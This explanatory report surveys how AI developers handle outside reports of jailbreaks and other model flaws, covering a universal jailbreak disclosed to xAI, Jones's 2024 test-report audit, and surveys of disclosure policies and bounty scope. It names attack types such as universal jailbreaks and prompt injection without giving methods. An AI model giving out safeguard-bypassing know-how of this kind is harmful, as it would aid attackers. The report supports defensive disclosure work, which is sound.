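# Field Audits of AI Developers' Vulnerability and Incident Reporting Channels

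## Reporting channels and how outsiders can test them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run channels where outsiders can report dangerous model output, ways around a model's safeguards, and security bugs. A channel may be an email address, a web form, a program that pays for reports, or a button in the product. A field audit tests how the developer handles reports in practice, rather than reviewing its written policy. Most of that handling happens inside the company, and the person who sent the report often learns little about it.

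In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, reported a way past the safeguards of a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He emailed the address the company gives for model problems and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

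He could infer little from that response beyond the fact that a mail system had accepted his message. Perhaps nobody read it, or someone read it and judged the problem minor or already known. The company may even have fixed the problem without writing back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from answering, since a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is a conjecture about motive, and an outsider could not distinguish such caution from an understaffed inbox.

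### Terms

A flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that violates a safety, security or other policy, whether or not it has caused harm. A chatbot that gives wrong doses for a children's medicine has a flaw. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a child falling ill after a parent followed the chatbot's advice. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats.

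These definitions are close to those in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a common reporting form. *FLARE-AI* also lists "hazard", the safety engineers' term, and defines it the same way as "vulnerability", the security professionals' term, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The two groups often work in different teams at a developer, which is one reason a report can reach the wrong team.

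A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, as Barton-Cooper's did.

A vulnerability disclosure program is a published policy on how to report flaws, which ones the developer accepts and what it will do about them. It offers no payment, whereas a bug bounty pays for valid reports. Anthropic ran a disclosure program on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs for many companies, until May, when it moved the program into its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

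In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or after an agreed waiting period, such as 90 days, called an embargo. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can pass the report to all of them and manage the embargo. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software since 1988.

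Safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend people who test and report in good faith within stated rules. Government agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom offer sample wording in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A company that adopts this wording says it "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". The sample wording does not cover account suspensions, which matter a lot to anyone testing a model through an ordinary login.

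### The stages of a report

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix, in that order. A person who wants to report a jailbreak must first find out where to send the report.

An outsider can check that stage almost completely. CISA recommends that companies put a file named security.txt on their websites, with contact details and a link to their disclosure policy. Anthropic's file links to a form on HackerOne. The contact for reporting jailbreaks is less clear. Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments gives one email address, while the disclosure policy it kept on HackerOne until May gave another. Only the company knows who reads each inbox and how often.

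A reporter knows what she sent and when if the channel gives her a copy, but some channels don't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button in Google's product, which lets a user label a response as unsafe. They found no acknowledgment, no way to track the complaint and nowhere to describe how they had produced the response. Even with a proper form, the reporter can't see what happens to the report after she sends it. OpenAI (2026), for example, runs separate bounties for safety and security problems and warns that it may reroute submissions between the two teams.

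Acknowledgment is the easiest stage to time. CISA suggests acknowledging a report within two to three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims for three in its policy on software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic committed to three in its disclosure program. But both companies excluded jailbreaks from those policies and directed reporters to other channels, so the researcher reporting the weapons advice cannot hold either company to the three-day target. She should also distinguish an automatic receipt from a reply by someone who has clearly read the report, because only the reply is evidence that triage has begun.

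Triage is the developer's first sorting of a report by validity, scope and severity. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage, and CERT/CC's table of who does what at each phase lists no task for the reporter during validation and prioritization. A request for more detail suggests that someone has tried to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product). Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, so a report can fail at triage because the form didn't ask for enough information, without the reporter knowing.

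An outsider can check a developer's severity grades only if the developer publishes its rubric. Anthropic has published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Graders score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may use their judgment to raise but not lower. A reporter could score the jailbreak the same way and compare the result with the developer's. The score for how easily an attacker could obtain it would depend partly on the reporter's own conduct, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. In the bounty programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,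 Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, participants never see the grading rubric. A participant who gets a low grade therefore can't tell whether the finding was weak or the grader made a mistake.

When a vendor fixes a reported flaw in ordinary software, the reporter helps to check the fix. CERT/CC lists "confirms fix" as the reporter's job during remediation, and CISA advises companies to share the details with the researcher so that she can verify them. A hosted model has no patch to download, so an outsider can only try the input again and see how the model responds, which may breach the developer's usage rules. Only the developer knows what it changed. Official testers can also have trouble verifying a fix. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder,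 an AI news site, a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying how well the final setup worked.

A developer can thank a reporter and leave the model unchanged, for instance because the triage team agreed with her but the engineers had other priorities. It can also repair a vulnerability without ever mentioning it, which security people call a silent fix. So a study that counts replies measures courtesy and staffing. These probably correlate with repair, but a study would have to retest the model as well as read the replies to establish how closely. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre of MIT remarks that neither a discreet email nor a public shaming on social media ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

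The last stage is publication. For ordinary software, this produces a public CVE record, which gives a disclosed vulnerability its own number. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers, and never to jailbreaks. An auditor who searches the CVE list will therefore not find the jailbreaks OpenAI has fixed.

### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

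With most software bugs, the same input on the same version gives the same failure, so one attempt after the patch is good evidence of whether the patch worked. A language model's output is partly random, so a jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others even when nothing has changed. The claim that it has stopped working is therefore statistical. If a jailbreak succeeds in a share p of independent attempts and the developer changes nothing, the chance that n new attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5 and five attempts, that is about 3%, so the researcher can be fairly confident that something has changed. For p = 0.1 it is 59%, and she would need 29 failures in a row to bring it under 5%. She also needs to have measured p before reporting the flaw. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that every report of this sort of flaw state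 how often the bad output appears.

Even after a convincing run of failed attempts, the tester can't be sure why they failed. The developer may have acted on her report or someone else's, replaced the model for unrelated reasons, or restricted her account after the first few attempts. A second tester using a new account can rule out the account restriction.

Randomness affects triage too. OpenAI accepts reports of attacker-planted text hijacking a user's AI agent only if a tester can reproduce the behavior at least half the time. This rule keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though someone who tried it on 50 users could expect to succeed with five.

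A patch for a jailbreak may also be partial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, says AISI found universal jailbreaks in each of several rounds of testing. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. In such a case, an auditor who resends only the original input would correctly record it as fixed but would miss any close variants that still work.

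Developers and researchers disagree about how much a single jailbreak report can achieve. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each is probably right about some jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. In an audit, an unfixed jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than an unfixed software bug, at least until the developer has explained what prevents a fix.

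The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Ordinary bugs can also spread through shared software components, but coordinators have long experience warning every vendor about those. With AI flaws, the finder mostly has to do this. Anthropic asked reporters whose finding affected several AI services to file separately with each company, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. If a researcher reports a flaw to only one company, the others probably won't hear about it.

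### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders have four ways of learning how a channel works, and they differ in how much the investigator controls what goes into it.

The first way to test a reporting channel is to read the developer's disclosure policy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. This method takes little effort, even across a whole industry, and can show that a channel is missing or that a developer excludes a kind of flaw, but it can't show whether anyone responds to reports.

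Reporters' accounts of real disclosures, such as Barton-Cooper's, follow an actual flaw, sometimes a grave one, through as many stages as the reporter could see. A single good account proves that a failure is possible, but how common it is remains unknown. People with a grievance have more reason to publish than people whose report went smoothly, and participants in some bounty programs have signed agreements that forbid them to publish at all.

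An investigator can create comparable cases by sending seeded reports, which are reports submitted to see how a developer handles them. A seeded report may contain a new flaw, a known flaw, a made-up flaw or a harmless test message. For example, an auditor might send the same known, low-risk flaw to ten developers in one week and log the days until a person replies. The auditor then learns whether each channel responded to that report on that occasion, under much more equal conditions than real disclosures offer. With only one report per company, though, a slow reply could be due to a bad process or to a reviewer being on holiday.

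In a randomized experiment, the investigator prepares many matched reports, randomly assigns each one to a route, such as the web form or email, and compares the outcomes. Social scientists call this design a correspondence study. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the route. The experiment isolates only the effect of the feature that the investigator varied, and only on outcomes visible from outside. It can show that the form gets more replies than email, but not what happened at triage to cause the difference. It also requires many reports, and an investigator can't responsibly produce a hundred real jailbreaks for chemical weapons.

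## Test reports to companies that signed safety pledges, 2024

In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, examined how 16 AI companies received reports of problems with their products. Over the previous seven months, the companies had made safety commitments to the US government, the UK government or both that covered reports from outsiders. Jones looked up each company's reporting process and then sent test reports to see whether it worked. His write-up, *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, is an early field audit of AI developers that used test reports.

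### What the companies had promised

Fifteen companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in 2023, seven in July and eight in September. Under the fourth of the eight commitments, signatories agree to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, or to include their AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The commitment doesn't require them to answer every report or to fix any of the weaknesses reported.

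The pledges were also narrow in scope. The July text applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the September text only to models more powerful than the company's own best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out both versions. Under a literal reading, a company that had released no such model by February 2024 could exclude its existing chatbot from any bounty and still keep its pledge.

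The British request came closer to what someone reporting a vulnerability needs. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* lists seven recipients: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The following month the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice. It recommends that processes for receiving reports of model vulnerabilities be clear, user-friendly and publicly described, and that they be based on existing ones for software. The processes must also work in practice, according to the guide.

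Companies did not have to follow the guide, which the UK government's accompanying announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, describes as a point of reference and not policy that companies must enact. Each company wrote its own answer. OpenAI, for instance, pointed to its bug bounty and invited the public to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. But that bounty excluded issues with OpenAI's models, according to Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. On the British side, Jones was therefore testing companies against what the government had asked for, which was sometimes more than they had offered.

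Jones based his definition of a model vulnerability on the British guide. The definition covers any safety or security issue in a model, including jailbreaks, privacy attacks, bias and even poor general performance, but not ordinary cybersecurity issues. It is much broader than what security teams mean by the word, and it includes most of what counts as a flaw.

### The scores

Jones scored each company out of 20 on how it received reports of both ordinary security bugs and model vulnerabilities. He listed Google DeepMind separately from its parent, Google, which had signed the American pledge.

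| Company | Pledge | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | US | 20 |
| NVIDIA | US | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | UK | 18 |
| Microsoft | US and UK | 18 |
| Inflection | US and UK | 16 |
| Meta | US and UK | 14 |
| Anthropic | US and UK | 13 |
| Cohere | US | 12 |
| OpenAI | US and UK | 12 |
| Salesforce | US | 9 |
| Adobe | US | 6 |
| Amazon | US and UK | 6 |
| IBM | US | 5 |
| Palantir | US | 5 |
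| Scale AI | US | 4 |
| Stability AI | US | 1 |

Jones calculated that a company would have scored 17, enough for fifth place, just by listing a contact email address and responding to queries. Twelve of the 16 companies scored less, so each must have fallen short on the address, the replies or both. Everything else a company might do was worth three points at most. A company could therefore come near the top without offering a bounty or prize, the one thing the American pledge requires. Jones's score measures compliance with the British request much better than compliance with the American pledge.

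Jones also looked for each company's press contact. He found every one within minutes, and every one was a plain email address. He thinks this suggests that companies can sort out a contact process when they have a stronger commercial incentive. The comparison does show that a large organization can publish an address, but it shows less about the work of handling the reports sent there. A press officer can answer many journalists from her desk, whereas a jailbreak report needs someone with the skill and access to reproduce it, and a well-publicized inbox will also attract plenty of worthless reports. That extra work might explain why a company replies slowly, but it doesn't explain why a company would fail to publish an address.

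The companies did much better on security bugs than on model vulnerabilities, and those that handled both through one procedure scored higher. Jones suggests that security processes may have had more testing, or that companies take them more seriously. The higher scores don't show that merging channels would help a company improve, because companies with experienced security teams may be the most likely to merge them, and one working inbox can earn credit for both kinds of report.

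Jones singled out NVIDIA for an exceptionally clear contact point for model vulnerabilities, and Google for paying for reports of them. Google (2023) had extended its bounty to AI in October and said this was to carry out the White House commitment. It had paid researchers more than $12 million across all its products the year before. But Transformer reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta all excluded jailbreaks. A company could evidently score 20 without paying for every kind of flaw in Jones's definition.

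Most of these companies fell short of the 17-point standard, which may itself be too low. Longpre and Appel argue that an email address alone is not an adequate channel. They want an interface that helps the developer with triage and lets a reporter stay anonymous and keep in touch with the developer while it reproduces and mitigates the flaw.

### Scores from public documents

Wang and colleagues assessed the same White House commitments without contacting the companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and bounty pages. The 16 companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

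Those totals have little to do with reporting channels, because only two of the 30 indicators concern outside reports. A company could fail both and still score 93%. The average score on those two indicators was 34%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 100%, while Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection scored 50%. The other eight scored 0%, including NVIDIA, which had tied for first place in Jones's table.

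Across the 15 companies in both studies, Jones's scores have a correlation of about 0.44 with the scores on those two indicators, or about 0.62 without NVIDIA. The rankings are therefore related, but a company can rank very differently in each. In both studies, companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed in September. The averages were 14.1 and 7.8 points in Jones's audit, and 69% and 45% in Wang and colleagues' overall scores.

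NVIDIA's two results can both be right because the assessments used different criteria. Jones gave credit for a clear contact point and for replies. Wang and colleagues looked for a bounty, contest or prize covering AI systems, as the pledge requires, and gave NVIDIA no points for one. NVIDIA seems to have had one of the industry's best reporting channels but to have offered no reward for using it.

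Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic both points because of a bounty for universal jailbreaks that the company opened in August 2024, six months after Jones's test.

OpenAI's compliance is harder to judge. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the pledge is so vague that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies". Wang and colleagues were stricter on one of their two indicators, which required a bounty that rewards reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues. They decided that OpenAI met it by December 2024, but Stein-Perlman had said in July that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. The program may have changed in between, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have read similar terms differently. Neither assessment involved writing to OpenAI, so the bounty could have had good terms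 while OpenAI was slow to answer messages about its models.

Google got one of two points for extending its existing bounty to AI and lost the other because it hadn't set up a new one. The pledge offers these as alternatives, so Google arguably did everything it had promised. Companies averaged 34% on this commitment, but if either alternative is enough, eight of the 16 kept it in full and the other eight showed no public evidence of keeping it.

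Scores based on documents depend heavily on what a company chooses to write down. Wang and colleagues gave Cohere no points because it described its invitation-only bounty in too little detail to evaluate. Jones had given Cohere 12 points, the same as OpenAI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence, since the signatories never agreed to document most of what they did. Outsiders can also ask companies directly, as Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did in 2024. Six of the first seven signatories replied, but she too found less evidence of progress on third-party reporting than on technical work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

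In a similar exercise in 2023 by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, fifteen reviewers compared six companies' published policies with the 42 practices in the British government's guide. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%, yet a few months later Jones gave Meta 14 points and Anthropic 13. The results don't contradict each other, because most of the 42 practices have nothing to do with outside reports. But they suggest that a general safety ranking is a poor way to guess whether a company responds to such reports.

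### How much weight the audit can bear

Jones scored the companies alone. The two people who scored companies for Wang and colleagues only had to choose between yes and no, and they still disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments before discussing them. Another auditor could easily have scored one of Jones's companies a point or two higher or lower, so the difference between OpenAI's 12 and Anthropic's 13 is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Google's 20 and Stability AI's 1 is too wide to be explained by the choice of auditor.

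Jones also tested the companies in a single month and sent each too few messages to support a firm ranking. The September signatories had had only about five months to set anything up, and the companies that answered the British request had had less than four. Some may still have been building a process when he tested them, though publishing an address and assigning someone to read the mail shouldn't take five months.

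A company's reply to a test report may not show how it would handle a serious one. Employees might answer a simple query politely but mishandle evidence of a universal jailbreak, or ignore an obvious test but act at once on a real danger. Tests also take staff time away from genuine reports, which limits how many an auditor can reasonably send. Jones didn't check whether companies fixed flaws, so a company could have earned 20 points without fixing any.

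The low scores are probably more informative than the high ones. When a company publishes no address or doesn't answer messages, someone who finds a serious flaw has nowhere to report it, however good the company's engineers are. A prompt reply shows only that a person has received the report.

### Changes since 2024

The February 2024 scores are now nearly three years old, and several of the companies have changed their channels. By July 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in critical, high-risk areas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). OpenAI has also started a bounty for ways around its safeguards, so neither company's score describes what it does today. British cyber and AI security agencies broadly welcomed both programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports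 Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in 2026 that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues could not find a bounty at NVIDIA, but the company has since added one. It runs the bounty and a disclosure program through Intigriti, a platform where more than 125,000 registered hackers can submit findings through a web portal. According to Intigriti's announcement, the purpose is to find cybersecurity issues, so someone reporting unsafe model output may still need the contact point that Jones praised.

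Google and Meta appear to have changed their programs less. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Google's program covered several kinds of attack on models, including training data extraction and model theft, but still excluded jailbreaks. Meta still limited its bounty to privacy and security issues. Current policies differ a good deal in what they accept, and a company's 2024 score is no guide to what its policy accepts now.

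The American pledge remains in force on paper. The signatories said they intended it to last until regulation covered the same ground, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitments survived when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Enthusiasm for such promises may have faded, however. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) covered a Future of Life Institute report which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The grades cover safety in general, so it is unclear from them whether reporting channels have got worse.

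Nobody appears to have repeated Jones's test. Later surveys, like that of Piao and colleagues, have mostly examined the channels without sending anything through them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a survey of 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. The survey found that developers often keep several inboxes for different kinds of report, and that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send one. This suggests that the first of Jones's two basics, an address people can find, is still a problem. There are no later scores for the second, whether anyone at these 16 companies replies.

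## What disclosure policies and reporting forms accept

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, also recorded which flaws each of the 264 AI vendors in their survey accepts reports of, and traced how the vendors' policies had changed since 2018. A later version of their paper takes its title, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, from Google's explanation of why it handles some AI problems through a separate channel.

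### The survey of 264 vendors

The team built its sample from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. It took the lists for nine AI categories, including foundation models, coding assistants and data science platforms, and merged products from the same company. It left out companies that only sell AI consulting or put a chatbot on their website. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so the firm has a reason to keep them complete. The sample covers mainstream AI products well, but the results may not hold for small companies that build on other companies' models.

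For each vendor, the team looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the vendor's own site. They found 168 policy documents, and they found no reporting channel at 96 vendors. They may have missed some channels, but they argue that someone reporting a flaw would have had similar trouble finding them.

They then divided each document into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws, and the team extracted 422 passages from their policies and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 passages, and one coded the rest. The two researchers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. To trace how the policies changed, the team compared archived versions and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and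 August 2025.

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure program without payment, and 8% offered only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no channel. Only 8% of companies that build foundation models lacked one, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make their lack of channels less serious than it looks.

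Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports, and 29 just add AI to their existing lists. Eight, including OpenAI at the time, offered a separate route with no reward.
- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These accept reports but don't mention AI flaws.
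- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** These refuse reports about AI or have no channel.

The labels "proactive" and "restrictive" are a little misleading. Only seven of the restrictive vendors explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are labeled that way because they publish no contact for any kind of flaw. A proactive vendor may still exclude jailbreaks, as Google and Meta do. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the team counted only 48 vendors as mentioning AI.

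Policies that mention AI also tend to be more complete. About 65% of them commit the company to a response time, compared with 31% of the others, and they are much more likely to include a safe harbor clause. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to write complete policies.

### How scope depends on the type of flaw

The team found 140 places where a policy put a particular kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for eight kinds. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its outputs, and data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI system mistakes for instructions. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

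| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are so small that if one more company accepted jailbreaks, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. Most of the 264 vendors are missing from the jailbreak row because they never mention jailbreaks. Still, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by the small counts.

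Some rows describe a result, such as access to someone's data, and others describe a technique, such as prompt injection, so one attack can fit both kinds of row. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most often accept flaws they define by the security rule an attacker breaks. A researcher who has used a prompt injection to read another customer's records is therefore probably better off reporting it as a data leak. An auditor who sends the same flaw to several companies should describe it identically to each, since the wording alone might change the answer.

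Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for ordinary bugs. Of the 33 bounty programs that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. The 41% may be too high, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and reporters are more likely to cover offensive chatbots than security bugs that a company has quietly fixed. Even so, members of the public who want to report one of these familiar harms will rarely find it in scope.

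Scope also changes quickly. The earliest recorded change dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Over half of the 205 changes concerned what was in or out of scope. A survey of policies soon goes out of date, so an auditor should save a copy of the rules on the day of each test.

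### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

When explaining why they exclude AI flaws, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, five said reporters couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Most of these explanations cover AI flaws in general, but Google addressed jailbreaks directly.

Google's rules stated that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That holds for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear at the user who asked it to, but other jailbreaks can help a user hurt people outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Google's statement is true of these cases only in the sense that matters to a traditional security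 team, which is that the user hasn't touched anyone else's account.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* avoided this problem with a narrower test. They excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already available online. This test separates trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones, so a company doesn't have to reject the whole category. It is harder to apply because someone with expert knowledge must judge how much the model added.

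Google also argued that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI wrote that problems with models are not standalone bugs that it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but some of their own evidence supports Google. Research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so a company that fixes one still has many left.

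But software companies can't remove every bug from their products either, and they still run bounties. Piao and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that research has found both modern computers and language models too complex to secure completely. So the difficulty of a complete fix can't by itself explain why vendors treat jailbreaks differently from software bugs. It is a better argument against paying for each variant than against receiving reports. A developer could pay only for new techniques and still want to know which old ones work.

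Meta objected that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced". That can justify rejecting a particular report, since staff can't investigate every odd response, but it is a weak reason to exclude all jailbreaks, because universal jailbreaks work consistently. Four of the nine most encouraging companies already accept otherwise excluded flaws if the reporter can reproduce them or supply strong proof.

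Some companies can more plausibly dismiss a reported output as expected behavior than others. Skyscanner, a travel search company, called some issues acceptable behavior for a language model, and an off-topic answer from a travel assistant may well be harmless. A developer that forbids users to seek weapons advice and builds safeguards to block it has less basis for calling that advice acceptable when someone reports that its model gave it.

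A more practical reason for excluding jailbreaks may be the work of reviewing reports. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports in a year and paid awards for nearly 600, or about 6%, even with jailbreaks out of scope. Anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so a bounty open to every attempt would probably attract many more weak reports. That would be a good argument for strict entry requirements, but not for having no route to report a serious finding.

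Researchers can sometimes be paid by someone other than the developer. 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, accepts jailbreaks of models from several developers, but excludes certain kinds for particular models. For example, it doesn't pay for jailbreaks of IBM's Granite that produce copyright violations or information about illicit substances.

### Twelve reporting systems

A flaw can be in scope and still be awkward to report. To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, and the others to security organizations, such as CERT/CC and MITRE, or to groups that collect AI flaws and incidents, such as AVID, AIAAIC and the OECD.

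| System | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI bounty) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (content report) | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
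| CISA | Security incidents | No | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | No | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | Yes | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Yes | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
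| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports and nine allow public disclosure. Among the four developer forms, only Anthropic's allowed anonymity. The researchers looked at that form in July 2025, and Anthropic has since moved its disclosure program into its bounty program, so this may no longer be true. Anonymity matters most for reports to developers, because finding a jailbreak usually means breaking the developer's usage rules, and the reporter may lose their account.

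The forms range from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which catalogs attacks on AI systems. The number of required fields is a better measure of the burden. MITRE requires only 15, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires at least 18. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail for triage. Most developers' forms are among the shorter ones, even though developers must reproduce the flaw.

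Long forms can also miss important information. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for this. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which an image model might produce. Possessing such an image or submitting it as evidence may be a crime, even if the reporter means well.

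### The current rules at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most recent comparison of bounties. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. In the July edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI got a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F, and the institute found no public bounty at any of the four.

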